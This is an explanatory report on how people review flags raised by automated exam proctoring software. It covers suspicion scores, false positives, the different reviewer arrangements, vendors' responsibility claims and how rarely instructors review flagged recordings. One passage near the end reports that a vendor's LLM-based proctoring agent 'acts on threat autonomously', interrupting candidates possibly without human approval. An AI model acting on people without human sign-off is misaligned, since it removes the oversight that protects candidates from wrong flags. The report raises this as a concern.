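# Human review of automated exam proctoring flags

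## What does a proctoring flag tell the person who receives it?

Remote proctoring is the supervision of an exam taken outside an exam hall, usually at home on a personal computer. Software records the candidate's webcam, microphone and screen. Universities use it for course exams, and professional bodies and language-test companies use it too. The first platforms appeared in 2008, and they spread quickly when COVID-19 closed campuses. In a 2020 poll cited in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2020), 54% of educational institutions reported using them.

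Many of the products also search the recording for patterns that the vendor or exam organiser treats as suspicious. A *flag* is the mark the software puts on a moment or a whole session when it finds a match; some sources call it an "alert" or "signal". A *suspicion score* is a percentage, level or colour that sums up the session's flags. The *reviewer*, who then examines the session, may be the course instructor, a university office, an employee of the vendor or the body that sets the exam. An *upheld flag* is one that the reviewer accepts as a sign that the candidate broke a rule.

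### One recorded exam

Suppose Hanna takes a closed-book accounting midterm at home. Her university uses Proctorio, one of the larger vendors, and her instructor has switched on the recording options that Proctorio (2021) described in a guide for exam administrators. The webcam films the whole session, and the software analyses the video for head and eye movements. The microphone records throughout, so a reviewer can later hear whether she talked to someone in the room. The software also records her screen, and another option logs every website she visits, with a picture of the page.

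Forty minutes into the exam, Hanna looks to her left for about four seconds. Later, a dog barks in the next flat. The software flags both moments. Hanna submits her answers without knowing about either flag, which is fairly common. Another vendor, Examity, also doesn't notify test-takers of their flags during or after the exam, according to its help page *Flag System*.

The University of Iowa's *Sample Message* is a form letter for instructors to send when sound in the room seems to have caused a high suspicion level and the student did nothing wrong. Oregon State University's *Proctorio Gradebook Guidance* advises instructors to give the audio setting less weight if the software flags almost every student's home for background noise.

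### Who sees the flag first

What happens to Hanna's two flags depends on the service her university bought.

In *AI-only proctoring*, the software records and flags, and the vendor supplies no human reviewer. Proctorio's automated product works this way. According to Proctorio's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company encrypts the recordings so that its staff cannot open them unless the institution grants temporary access for technical support. Any human review of Hanna's four seconds therefore has to come from the university.

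In *record-and-review proctoring*, a trained person watches the recording, or its flagged parts, after the exam. Meazure Learning, the company behind the ProctorU platform, describes two versions that it sells. In *Review+*, a live proctor starts the session and other staff review it later. In *Record+*, the session starts automatically. The company says that in both versions the software flags activity, but an incident report goes further only if a certified proctor confirms that the exam's rules forbid the activity. Meazure Learning's *Proctoring Process Overview* (2022) lists what its proctors note down, including another person in the room, speaking aloud, unpermitted breaks and, where the exam allows no resources, looking off screen. A proctor would probably dismiss the dog, but a strict one might still write up the glance. Hanna's instructor would then receive a report with notes and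 video instead of only a flag.

In *live proctoring*, a person watches during the exam and can step in. One proctor may watch and message several candidates at once, according to ProctorExam's *Live Proctoring*. The service can also include automated detection. Boise State University's comparison of ProctorU's options for its instructors lists the same detection for the live and recorded versions. The difference is when a person responds. Coghlan and colleagues point out that an invigilator in a hall mostly prevents misconduct by warning the student on the spot, with no charge of dishonesty. A live proctor can do the same. Someone who finds Hanna's glance the next day can only let it go or raise it as possible misconduct.

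Product names are a poor guide to which service a university has. *ProctorU Service Line Comparison*, from a Louisiana help desk and updated in March 2026, lists Record+ as "Fully Automated with AI" at $6.50 a quiz, against $15 for a one-hour live session. But Meazure Learning states that its proctors watch every minute of every Record+ session. The University of Illinois' *ProctorU* page calls Record+ an automated tool, then describes live proctors reviewing the recording after software does. Some of the confusion is historical, because Record+ had no human proctors until ProctorU gave up AI-only proctoring in 2021. The difference matters to instructors because a flag that a trained person has already checked is different evidence from one that no person has seen.

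### What the instructor's screen shows

Hanna's university has the AI-only service, so her instructor opens the results page. According to Cal State Fullerton's *Proctorio Gradebook Overview*, the page has one row per student, with the submission time, exam score, any abnormalities and a "suspicion level". The software computes this percentage from the number of video frames it deemed suspicious and any behaviour it classed as abnormal, then ranks the class from highest, in red, to lowest, in green. Clicking on Hanna's row opens her recording, a timeline in red, yellow and green, and an incident log with a short message for each flag. Proctorio has since renamed the page the Review Center because "Gradebook" suggested grading, according to the Online Learning Consortium's *Proctorio's Revamped Review Center*.

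Respondus Monitor, a competing product, gives each session a "Review Priority" of Low, Medium or High, with a bar that runs from green to red. Respondus computes the rating from weighted data on the webcam video, the computer and network, and the student's interaction with the exam. Many of the flags that feed into it have little to do with conduct, such as a dropped internet connection, an unplugged webcam, or a video frame rate that the software itself lowered because the connection was slow. The University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns that sessions shorter than a minute are often rated "high", mostly in practice exams.

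A suspicion percentage helps an instructor decide which recordings to review first. It is not the probability that a student cheated, because the instructor can change it after the exam without any change to the recording. According to Taft College's *Reviewing Exams with Proctorio* (2020), switching from the Lenient to the Moderate setting raises students' suspicion levels, and switching back lowers them. In Respondus Monitor, scores and rankings also change as soon as an instructor picks another sensitivity level, according to Grand Valley State University's *Sensitivity Levels for Respondus Monitor Proctoring Results* (2024). Oregon State University advises instructors to choose settings that flag some students but not all, ideally leaving only a few scores that warrant review. That is sensible advice for someone with many recordings and little time, but it means the scores depend partly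 on how much time the reviewer has.

Proctorio itself calls the suspicion level "just a data point" and adds that it stands at zero until an administrator changes the settings.

### A glance, an unusual glance, and cheating

Someone who reads the flag on Hanna's glance might conclude that the software detected a glance, that the glance was unusual, or that Hanna cheated. These conclusions need very different evidence, but they are easy to confuse on a screen that shows all of them as the same red bar.

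The flag is good evidence that the software detected something, but weaker evidence that Hanna looked away, because face detection can fail under ordinary conditions. Respondus gives the example of a student whom the software marks as missing while the face is clearly visible, and lists things that make detection worse, including baseball caps, a window behind the student, dim light, hands on the face, and reflective glasses. An earlier version of this guidance, which survives in the University of Central Arkansas' *Respondus Monitor*, told instructors that flags relying on face detection were often incorrect and that false positives outnumbered true ones. The current version drops that statement and says only that Respondus aims to reduce false positives. Neither version gives a rate, so the reader cannot tell whether the software improved or Respondus only changed the wording.

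The instructor needs something to compare the glance with before calling it unusual. Some of Proctorio's measures compare each student's behaviour with that of the rest of the class. Cal State Fullerton notes that this comparison needs more than three attempts and recommends using the result only after everyone has finished. Oregon State University doubts that comparing students' surroundings helps in small classes. With those cautions, a flag based on a class comparison can support the claim that Hanna behaved differently from her classmates on that exam.

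Different from classmates is still a long way from dishonest. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams*, interviewed five university teachers with experience of proctoring online exams, one of them a co-author. The teachers observed that students turn their heads to read a long question, and that drinking water involves enough head movement to register as abnormal. One of them recommended comparing a student with peers on the same question, since the question itself may cause the movement. Coghlan and colleagues add that people with disabilities may not move in the way the software's model of normal behaviour expects. Pace can count as well. Linkletter (2025), in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*, quotes a Washington Post report that a student can draw a flag for finishing too quickly or too slowly. (Linkletter is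 a critic, and Proctorio sued him in 2020.)

Whether Hanna cheated depends on what the exam's rules were and whether she broke them, and the software's detection does not settle either question. The University of Pittsburgh's *Proctorio Support Guide (Instructor)* warns that open-book exams tend to trigger "false flags" because students keep looking down at their notes. In a closed-book exam, the same movement might be a violation. The University of Iowa's *Respondus Lockdown Browser and Monitor*, a sheet for dentistry students, counts fidgeting and short looks up, down or sideways as normal test-taking. Hanna's glance would be cheating only if there was something forbidden to her left and she used it, and the flag doesn't show what was there.

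Some flags are much easier to judge than others. If the software reports that a different person has sat down at the computer, a reviewer can check this in seconds, with little left to interpret. Coghlan and colleagues contrast such cases with flags for low voices or slight changes in lighting, which an instructor may not know how to interpret even after watching the clip.

Vendors agree that a flag does not prove cheating. The first tip on the Respondus page is "Flags aren't cheating", and Proctorio describes its product as incapable of making a decision. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2021 that proctoring companies advertised their ability to detect cheating but, when challenged, insisted that the educator made every determination. Proctorio's own 2021 guide gives this objection some support. It presents the timeline as a display of "potential incidents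 of academic dishonesty", a strong label for four seconds of head movement. Linkletter counts the ranking by suspicion level as automated decision-making. That overstates it, though the ranking does determine whose recording the instructor is likely to open first.

### False positives, base rates and other evidence

A *false positive* is a flag on someone who broke no rule, as with Hanna's dog. Respondus uses the term more narrowly, for a flag on an event that did not happen, such as a "missing" student who is plainly there. If Hanna leaves the frame to pick up a pencil, the flag is accurate and Respondus would not count it as an error, even though she has done nothing wrong. Accuracy claims are ambiguous in the same way. Coghlan and colleagues quote a company representative whose algorithm supposedly "auto-flags a variety of suspicious cases with 95%+ accuracy". That could mean that 95%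 of the flagged behaviours took place, or that 95% of the flagged students cheated.

The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who broke the rules. If four of the two hundred students in Hanna's course used hidden notes, the base rate is 2%. Some of the other 196 also look away from their screens or have dogs barking nearby, so honest students can make up most of the flagged group even when the software detects every event correctly.

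*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. An instructor who accepts a flag without playing the clip shows it. So does an instructor who plays the clip and finds Hanna's glance furtive because she is at the top of the list in red, but would have ignored the same glance in a green row. Coghlan and colleagues raise a harder version of the problem. ProctorU promoted its software partly on its ability to pick up whispers, shadows and reflections that a person might miss. When the software flags one of these, a reviewer may replay the moment and perceive nothing. The reviewer then has to drop the flag or accept it without anyone having confirmed it.

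*Corroborating evidence* is evidence of a violation that does not depend on the flag itself. A phone visible in Hanna's lap or a second voice reading out answers would count. The University of Florida's *Online Proctoring* page, written for instructors who use a product called Honorlock, suggests checking a few minutes of video on either side of the flag, sounds such as typing or mouse clicks, and the room scan, which may reveal a second monitor. A high suspicion score does not count, because the software calculated it from the same glance and bark that it flagged.

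## Who reviews a flag, and who decides what it means?

A reviewer decides whether to uphold Hanna's flags, and someone with authority over the exam then decides whether she committed misconduct and what the penalty should be. In a small course, her instructor may do most of both jobs. In a licensing exam, a contractor's staff may watch the recording first and leave the misconduct decision to the licensing body. These arrangements differ most in what the reviewer knows about the candidate and whether the reviewer can ask the candidate a question during the exam.

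| Reviewer | What they see | What they know | Can the candidate explain on the spot? | Who makes the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course instructor | Every flag and the whole recording | The student, the course and the exam's rules | No | Instructor or university conduct process |
| Central university office | Every flag and the whole recording | University policy, but seldom the student or the course | No | University conduct process |
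| Vendor staff, after the exam | The whole recording | The written rules and any accommodations on file | No | University or exam body |
| Live proctor | Webcam and screen during the exam, for several candidates at once | The written rules and any accommodations on file | Yes | University or exam body |
| Exam body's own reviewers | The recording, often with a vendor's report | The exam's rules and the candidate's file | Rarely | Exam body |

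### The instructor, or an office that does it for everyone

California State University, Chico uses Proctorio's automated service with no live proctor, and the instructor reviews the flags. The university's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ*, revised in September 2026, asks instructors to review the complete attempt and consider the exam's instructions, the permitted materials, the student's approved accommodations, any technical problems and the context of the flagged event. The instructor is the best person to do most of this. Hanna's instructor, for example, wrote the exam, so he knows that it was closed-book and which question she was on when she looked left.

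The instructor may know much less about the software. Training is available but Chico doesn't require it, although it expects instructors to understand the settings and the results before they use the tool. In a letter to six US senators, Proctorio (2021) wrote that it assigned two managers to each customer and that more than 40,000 faculty members were using its online course. The instructor also has to fit the reviewing around his teaching, which many don't manage to do. If he suspects misconduct, Chico sends him to the university's conduct procedures and tells him not to rely on the flag alone. Hanna gets no chance to explain until somebody contacts her.

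A university can instead have a central office review flags first, as the University of Iowa did. Staff who see flags from every course get practice, and they can treat a glance the same way in accounting and in nursing. But they have never met Hanna, and they need the instructor to tell them what the exam allowed.

University staff can also watch during the exam. According to Utah Education Network's *SmarterProctoring by SmarterServices*, SmarterProctoring's testing-centre software lets a centre's proctors monitor students remotely and exchange messages with them. Proctorio sells a similar option, Be Your Own Proctor, in which the institution's staff oversee exams in real time. Either option would let Hanna explain, during the exam, what she was looking at.

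### Vendor staff who watch afterwards

Under Meazure Learning's Record+ and Review+, company reviewers watch the recording within 72 hours of the exam. The company says they finish 99% of reviews within 24 hours. Instructors then receive reports only of what a proctor has confirmed.

Honorlock sells a similar service as an add-on. According to its *Flexible Proctoring Options for Higher Education & Corporate*, proctors watch every minute of the sessions the customer selects, and they verify, remove and add flags. By adding flags, they can catch what the software missed, whereas a reviewer who plays only the flagged clips can correct false positives but not missed incidents.

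Proctorio told the senators that its staff analysed recordings and narrowed down what the customer should look at first. The customer still received all the raw data, including recordings of candidates the staff had not prioritised, so an instructor could check the company's work.

These reviewers have more training than most instructors. According to Meazure Learning's *Proctoring in Focus, Part 2*, the company's proctors go through weeks of supervised work and a set of certification exams, and its compliance team audits them without warning. They know only what the university has entered about Hanna in the system. ProctorU (2020), also writing to the senators, explained that institutions enter accommodations, such as extra time, before the test. If nobody has entered the condition that makes Hanna turn her head, the reviewer has to judge the movement without knowing its cause.

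When a company filters the flags, the instructor saves hours but has little reason to check what the company confirmed and no prompt to look for what it dismissed. EFF warned in 2021 that more human review by vendors might lead teachers to ignore even more false flags, because they would trust the company to decide for them.

### A live proctor

A live proctor can ask Hanna about the glance while she still remembers it. At Meazure Learning, a "launcher" checks her identity and stays with her until the first question, and then a proctor takes over. If the proctor suspects something, an intervention specialist joins the session while the proctor goes back to the other candidates. According to the company's *Empathy and Integrity*, the specialist's priority is to find out whether the cause is a technical fault, a misunderstanding, a lapse of judgment or an attempt to cheat.

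ProctorU told the senators that in a significant number of cases a simple reminder, such as asking the candidate to put away a phone, had prevented a violation or an inquiry. When there is something to report, the proctor doesn't decide the consequence, and Meazure Learning says its staff audit the incident before the client sees it.

Most figures for how many candidates one proctor watches come from companies that sell proctoring, so the true number is hard to establish. Meazure Learning says a proctor handles one candidate at a time during start-up and up to four once the exam is under way. The University of Florida tells its instructors that a ProctorU proctor watches three to five exams at a time. Competitors give higher figures. Honorlock's *Live Pop-In* criticises older services for making one person watch 12 screens, and *Proctoring 101* from Proview, which sells AI proctoring, mentions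 10 to 12 candidates. Neither company says whose proctors work like this. Three to five is a reasonable figure for ProctorU, but these sources don't establish an industry average.

### Honorlock's chat intervention

In Live Pop-In, Honorlock's main service, software monitors the exam and a human proctor looks at a session only after an alert. The proctor first checks the behaviour in what Honorlock calls an "analysis window". If it looks like misconduct, the proctor enters the exam by chat and deals with the candidate one to one. According to the University of Minnesota, which offers Honorlock to its instructors, the proctor also pauses the exam.

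One serious event may be enough to trigger this, since Minnesota describes the trigger as "highly suspicious" behaviour. University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts* separates events that the software only marks, such as a sound above a certain level or an attempt to copy text, from events that concern the live proctor, and grades the second group by risk. Background noise, poor lighting and the lack of a shirt are low risk. Headphones and a second device in view are medium risk. Using the second device, leaving the camera's view, covering the webcam and getting help from another person are high risk.

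Hanna's dog would be low risk. Her glance is on neither list, though "other suspicious activity" leaves room for it.

In Honorlock's sponsored 2022 article *Combining AI with Human Oversight*, the company's product head, Jordan Adair, gave an example of what human review adds. The software listens for phrases such as "OK Google", which might mean that a student is asking a voice assistant for answers. But a student talking through a question might say, "Okay, Google was founded in 1998". A proctor who checks the alert can hear the difference and leave the student alone. Adair, whose company sells proctoring that combines AI with human review, concluded that AI "shouldn't be used alone".

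Unlike continuous watching, Live Pop-In relies on the software to alert a proctor, so if the software misses something, no proctor looks. Meazure Learning makes a related criticism of its competitors, arguing that proctors who only "pop in" are less able to respond to what happens in a session. Live Pop-In can also disrupt honest candidates, because a proctor who responds to a false alert interrupts the exam, even if the chat clears things up within a minute.

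The chat doesn't determine what a flag means either. According to the University of Minnesota's *What is Honorlock?*, instructors review the alerts and recordings afterwards and decide whether to follow up.

### Exam bodies with their own reviewers

Professional and language exams have no course instructor, so the body that sets the exam has to find its own reviewers or hire them. The State Bar of California used ExamSoft's software for its bar exam. Staff at ExamSoft's proctoring partners watch the videos first, and the client then makes the final decision. Sebastian Vos, the company's chief executive, explained in *Responding to Senators* that ExamSoft shares the videos with those partners but no personally identifiable information, while the client receives everything. The people who watch first may therefore have only the recording to go on. That protects the candidate's privacy and may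 reduce some kinds of bias, but these reviewers can't know about a medical condition unless someone tells them.

Duolingo has its own people review sessions of its English test. Other exam bodies set a threshold and leave the rest to a service. A brochure from DEAC, a US accreditor of distance education, describes a monitoring platform called Observer that combines data about the test itself, the candidate's behaviour during the session, and the usual video, audio and screen feeds into a running risk score. The exam body sets the threshold, and when a session's score passes it, a human analyst assesses the session in real time. Several small signals can therefore add up to trigger a review. A stricter threshold sends the analyst more cheats but also more honest candidates.

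An exam body has less evidence than a university of how a candidate normally behaves, because it may have seen her only once. She usually has to explain herself to strangers after the exam, and the decision may affect her licence to work.

### Who is responsible for a wrong flag?

Late in 2020, six Democratic senators asked Proctorio, ProctorU and ExamSoft how their software detected possible cheating and how they knew it was accurate for all students, including those with disabilities. All three companies replied that the institution decides what a flag means.

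Proctorio wrote that "our software does not make any determinations about breaches of exam integrity", and that it therefore could not make inaccurate ones. It said the same of its paid human reviewers, who only flagged possible violations for the customer. ProctorU compared its software to a smoke detector. When it goes off, a person has to decide whether there is a fire or just burnt toast. Vos wrote that people at the institution, never the software or the virtual proctors, make the final determination.

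EFF called this blame-shifting, because the same companies had advertised detection. ProctorU had promoted "fully automated online proctoring", and ExamSoft had promoted "Advanced A.I. software" for detecting abnormal behaviour that might signal dishonesty. A Texas State University page on Proctorio also claims that the service "eliminates human error, bias" and much of the expense of remote proctoring, but human error and bias remain if people make every decision.

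The vendors have a good case on one point, that the university should decide what a flag means. Proctorio can't know whether Hanna was allowed notes unless her instructor tells it, and it lets the instructor decide how much looking away from the screen counts. Only the university can hear her side and impose a penalty. Students would be worse off if a company decided their cases from a video and a settings page.

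The proctoring companies assume that somebody reviews the recording, which is the weaker part of their case. Proctorio told the senators that an inaccuracy caused by a disability would not make a student fail, because the administrator would need to review the raw data before acting. Careful customers do this, but ProctorU itself reported a few months later that only about one instructor in ten watched the videos of flagged students.

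ProctorU's letter has the same problem. It stated that nearly 95% of the company's sessions had live proctors and that customers handled the human review of the remaining 5%. EFF accused ProctorU of doublespeak for stressing its human proctors while selling an automated service, which is a little unfair, since the letter disclosed the 5%. But ProctorU counted 4.4 million tests in 2020, and 5% of that is about 220,000 sessions. The company also promised that a computer never made a determination on its own, and for those sessions the promise depended entirely on whether customers did the review.

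EFF overreaches too when it infers from the low review rates that schools had been punishing students on automated results alone, "perhaps the majority of the time". An instructor who never opens the results page may be punishing nobody, and the rates don't distinguish that instructor from one who punishes students based on the score.

Vendors are right that they don't make determinations if a "determination" means a formal finding of misconduct. But when a vendor's reviewer dismisses a flag, that usually ends the matter, because the instructor never hears about it. In live sessions, likewise, the human proctor "decides what is happening", according to ProctorU's letter. The disclaimer is therefore most accurate for AI-only proctoring, where the vendor leaves every judgment to the customer, but that is also where a wrong flag is most likely to go unchecked.

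I think the smoke detector is a good comparison, but vendors are still responsible for how often they raise a false alarm. Institutions are responsible for their findings, just as the person in the house has to look before calling the fire brigade. But a detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a bad one, and people eventually stop checking it. EFF asked each company to publish how many videos people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage, which would help hold both vendors and institutions accountable.

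### What vendors sell in 2026

Universities are still buying AI-only proctoring. Ohio University replaced its previous product with Proctorio on July 1, 2026, partly because of the lower cost, and charges students $3 an exam. Live proctoring is not switched on, according to the university's *Getting Started With Proctorio (Instructors)*. Proctorio's *A solution to protect a variety of assessments* lists live proctoring and professional review by its own staff. In 2021, however, the company told the senators that the vast majority of its customers chose the automated service and that it encouraged them to.

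Oklahoma State University encourages instructors to choose Record+ unless the exam is on paper, because Record+ is cheaper for students and causes fewer technical problems. The university's *Meazure/ProctorU* lists a 2026–27 fee of $6.61 for Record+ regardless of exam length, while live proctoring fees rise with length to $34.17 for more than three hours.

Meazure Learning's *Convenient and Flexible Online Test Proctoring* promises that a certified proctor reviews every session, but a purchasing agreement for UK and Irish universities allowed an exception. Chest's *Meazure Learning* describes an automated service, covered by an agreement that ran from May 2023 to April 2026, in which the company would audit each session or, as a new option, the university could "opt to review the exam themselves". A university that chose to do its own review was effectively buying AI-only proctoring, two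 years after the company had given it up.

Honorlock builds its exam service around human review, but in its newer product for job interviews, the AI flags suspicious behaviour for the employer's own team to review. Constructor, another vendor, sells both kinds of service. Its *Why remote exams need AI proctoring software in 2026* says that a person confirms every flag in its live and record-and-review services, which implies that nobody at the company does so in the automated one.

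AI is also taking over some of the live proctor's work, although how much varies by vendor. Kryterion uses it as "a powerful second set of eyes" for human proctors. Its software flags phones, extra faces and candidates who leave the camera's view, and the proctor decides what to do.

Talview goes much further with Alvy, an AI agent built on large language models. Talview says the latest version helps candidates directly so that they don't have to wait for a person. Meazure Learning gives that work to its launchers and support staff. Alvy can also intervene. Talview's comparison lists "Manual review needed" for older AI proctoring and "Acts on threat autonomously" for Alvy.

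Talview's service still involves people. The same release includes a screen for human proctors and a workflow for reviewing flagged sessions, and Talview's *Meet Alvy, Your AI Proctor* describes the agent's mission as augmenting human proctors. It also claims 95% accuracy in identifying cheating, which is as ambiguous as the similar figure in the previous section. All of these descriptions come from the company, and they don't show how often Alvy interrupts someone without a person's approval.

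This would change how live proctoring helps Hanna. A human proctor who asks about the glance can listen to her answer and drop the matter. If an agent interrupts her because of the dog, she has to explain it to the agent, and a person may hear about it only if someone reviews the session later.

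## How often do instructors review flagged recordings, and how long does it take?

Two published figures suggest that instructors leave most flagged recordings unwatched. One comes from ProctorU, which analyzed its own customers' data in 2021, and the other from an internal audit of online courses at the University of Iowa. ProctorU misquoted the Iowa figure in the press release that announced its own.

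### ProctorU's 11%

ProctorU said it ended AI-only proctoring in May 2021 partly because its customers were not reviewing most flagged sessions. Schools and testing authorities had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that its AI tools tagged for suspicious activity (ProctorU, 2021). The company had sold its cheapest package on the condition that instructors would review any report the software produced, according to *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* (2021), Get Me Educated's repost of an Inside Higher Ed article.

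ProctorU didn't publish how many sessions it counted, when they took place or what qualified as a review, so it's unclear whether the 11% includes instructors who closed a recording after ten seconds.

It is also slightly unclear whether the 11% is a share of flagged sessions or of all recorded sessions. A few days after the announcement, McFarland (2021), who was ProctorU's chief executive, gave the same number in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work* as a share of "the sessions we have recorded", which would include sessions without flags. Suppose the company had recorded 1,000 sessions and the software had flagged 400 of them. According to the press release, customers would have reviewed 44 flagged sessions. In McFarland's version, they would have reviewed 110 sessions, which would be more than a quarter of the flagged ones if all 110 had flags. The press release is more specific,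 and McFarland was probably describing the same figure more loosely for an opinion article.

In both versions, ProctorU's 11% is a share of sessions, so "one instructor in ten" is only a loose paraphrase. With nine instructors who have 45 flagged sessions each, the rate would be 11% if one of them reviewed every session and the other eight reviewed none. It would also be 11% if each watched only their five sessions with the highest suspicion scores, which is more or less how the ranking is meant to be used.

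ProctorU also stood to gain from a low number, because it was about to sell human review to the same customers, but the number made a product it had been selling look bad. The number is best read as a rough estimate, unchecked by outsiders, from someone with access to the data.

### The Iowa audit

Many instructors at the University of Iowa used Proctorio, and the university's Distance and Online Education office offered to review the alerts for them. Auditors for the state's Board of Regents examined online courses from fall 2019, before the pandemic. They found that 73% of instructors had declined the office's help, according to the newspaper article *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020). Only 14% of alerts in those instructors' courses were reviewed, while the office reviewed more than 90% of alerts for the other 27% of instructors.

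The percentages come from Miller's account of the audit. The official summary, in the Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020), recommends "procedures to consistently review Proctorio alerts" but gives no numbers.

Instructors chose whether to accept the office's offer, so the large gap between 14% and 90% may partly reflect differences between the two groups. Those who declined may have cared less about the alerts or learned that most of theirs meant nothing, but Miller doesn't report their reasons. The office's result shows that a review rate above 90% was possible when reviewing was part of somebody's job, though the same staff might not have kept up if every instructor had accepted.

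The auditors wrote that the unreviewed alerts were "increasing the risk that academic misconduct may go undetected", and they wanted a process to hold instructors accountable for failing to review alerts appropriately. Their concern did not include students accused because of a flag, at least as Miller reports it. That makes sense, because auditors check whether controls work, and they see an unopened alert as a control failure.

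Iowa's managers responded by making the office's review the default for instructors using Proctorio, so instructors no longer had to decide during their busiest weeks. Previously, an instructor who turned down the office's offer and then ran out of time got no review.

It is harder to say how well this worked. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2021) came out in June 2021, about a week after ProctorU cited the audit, and the auditors' follow-up was not due until September. *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2022) lists the follow-up as closed but gives no new review rate. Central review continued at Iowa after the university stopped using Proctorio. The University of Iowa's *Exams and Proctoring* page, dated 2024, lists "exam integrity review of recorded exam sessions" with Honorlock as part of a full support package for sections taught entirely online.

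### How the 14% changed in the retelling

ProctorU cited the Iowa audit as independent support for its own figure. According to ProctorU, the audit found that faculty had reviewed just 14% of the test sessions flagged for possible rule violations. eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software-driven online proctoring* (2021) repeated the claim almost word for word.

This version omits the most important qualification, that the 14% applies only to courses whose instructors had turned down the office's help. It also replaces alerts with sessions, although one session can contain several alerts. Other people have shortened the figure further, to 14% of faculty, which changes the unit again. That version would count an instructor who reviewed three out of twenty alerts as a reviewer, while the audit would count 15% of that instructor's alerts as reviewed.

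The missing qualification matters because the overall share of alerts reviewed may have been roughly 35%, more than twice the figure ProctorU gave. If Iowa had 100 instructors and each received 100 alerts, the 73 who declined help would have had 7,300 alerts, of which about 1,020 were reviewed. The office would have reviewed at least 2,430 of the remaining 2,700, for a total of about 3,450 out of 10,000. The true share could be higher or lower, because the instructors who declined may have had more or fewer alerts than the others.

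ProctorU's broader point still mostly holds after the correction. In the same calculation, reviews in the courses without the office's help make up only about 10% of all alerts, close to the company's 11%. Iowa's instructors reviewed very little when they did the job themselves. But the audit also found an arrangement inside the university that worked much better, which the press release does not mention.

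### What nine hours of reviewing covers

ProctorU said the rate was low because reviewing takes too long. It estimated that an instructor could need nine hours to review the recordings of one 60-minute exam in a class of 150 students. McFarland estimated that doing this properly would take more than nine hours.

Nine hours works out to 3.6 minutes per student. The 150 recordings total 150 hours, so the instructor would see 6% of the footage at normal speed. ProctorU doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate, but it clearly doesn't assume that anyone watches whole exams.

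The time depends heavily on what the instructor counts as review. The table below uses ProctorU's class, and its last two rows are based on the assumption that the software flags one student in five.

| What the instructor does | Time for one exam |
|---|---|
| Watches all 150 recordings at normal speed | 150 hours |
| Watches all 150 recordings at double speed | 75 hours |
| Spends 3.6 minutes on each of the 150 students | 9 hours |
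| Watches the 30 flagged recordings in full | 30 hours |
| Spends 3.6 minutes on each of the 30 flagged students | 1 hour 48 minutes |

The workload in the last row looks manageable, and an instructor who had only that much to do would have less excuse for not reviewing recordings than ProctorU's nine hours suggests. But 3.6 minutes is a short time to judge a flagged session. If Hanna's instructor follows the University of Florida's advice to watch two minutes on either side of each flag, he needs eight minutes for her two flags, before he checks the room scan or her accommodations. Reviewing the complete attempt, as California State University, Chico asks, would take an hour per flagged student at normal speed.

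ProctorU's class of 150 is large but not unusual among courses that use this software. The University of Colorado Boulder collected usage data when its faculty assembly considered whether the campus should keep paying for Proctorio. *Proctorio Review at CU-Boulder Report* (Casagrand, Myers and Szentkirályi, 2021) gives an average of 135 students per course in Arts and Sciences and 99 in the business school for courses using Proctorio. At 3.6 minutes a student, reviewing one exam would take about eight hours for the average Arts and Sciences course and six for the average business course.

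The same report makes it possible to estimate the review load for a whole university. Proctorio counted 329,013 proctored assessments at Boulder, with 358 instructors using it in fall 2020, 309 in spring and 109 in summer. Reviewing every session for 3.6 minutes would take about 19,700 hours, or roughly 25 hours per instructor per term, which is more than half a working week on top of grading. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Casagrand and colleagues warn that the figures from Proctorio and from the university's own offices don't match well, and many of the assessments may have been short quizzes that need less time.

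AI-only proctoring looks cheap partly because its price excludes instructors' review time. In the article that Get Me Educated reposted, Jodi Feeney of Respondus said that a typical university spent less than 25 cents per session on Respondus Monitor, while live proctoring often cost $25 an exam. For 150 students, that is under $40 for Respondus Monitor and $3,750 for live proctoring. Feeney's comparison holds up even with nine hours of reviewing added, because live proctoring would be cheaper only if an instructor's hour cost more than about $400.

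The comparison with record-and-review proctoring is much closer. For 150 students, Oklahoma State University's $6.61 fee for Record+ comes to about $540 more than Ohio University's $3 fee for automated Proctorio, or $60 for each of the nine hours of instructor review. That overstates the saving somewhat, because the instructor still has to read the company's reports and decide what to do about them. Students pay the fee, while the instructor does the review or skips it and spends no time on it.

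### Why instructors review, or don't

Surveys of instructors cover attitudes to proctoring more than reviewing habits. For *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), Balash, Korkes and colleagues invited 3,460 people who had taught at George Washington University in 2020–21, and 125 completed the survey. Only 26 of them had used online proctoring, and the paper does not report a review rate. The percentages mean little with so few users at one university, but the written answers help explain why an instructor might not review a recording.

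Some instructors had no recordings to review. Of the 26 users, 21 had turned on the lockdown browser, which stops students from opening other programs or websites, but only 13 had turned on webcam recording. Asked whether the tool had reported any potential cheating, 14 said no, ten said yes and two were unsure. Those who said no may have had no reports to review, or may never have looked for them.

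Staffing was also a problem. A business instructor said, "we don't have enough staff for watching/proctoring". Reviewing was also a frequent task, since 17 of the 26 instructors had given at least five proctored assessments. One instructor in the medical school disliked watching students in their homes. Another found that students were so nervous about the camera that they emailed to explain their movements, which gave the instructor more to read but resolved nothing. The instructor concluded that cheating would be difficult to prove from the recordings and stopped using the camera halfway through the course.

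Even after clearing a student, an instructor may have more work, such as sending the University of Iowa's form letter about noise in the room.

At Boulder, too, faculty who used Proctorio and members of the Honor Code Advisory Board told Casagrand and colleagues that its data were not enough on their own to find a student responsible for dishonesty. Instructors have less reason to spend an hour reviewing a recording if it will seldom produce a case that holds up. But the same faculty found reviewing useful because when they confronted students with what they had seen, the students either gave a plausible explanation or admitted to cheating. These conversations can go well only if the instructor has watched the recording first.

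The committee relied on informal conversations, and it acknowledges that enthusiastic users were over-represented. Its account is useful mainly for the reasons people gave.

Some instructors routinely review recordings. One instructor in the study by Balash and colleagues had turned off the software's warnings to students whose faces left the frame but watched the recordings afterwards for "egregious violations". This is a sensible way to use limited time. Small infractions will slip through, but the approach doesn't depend on the software being right about every glance.

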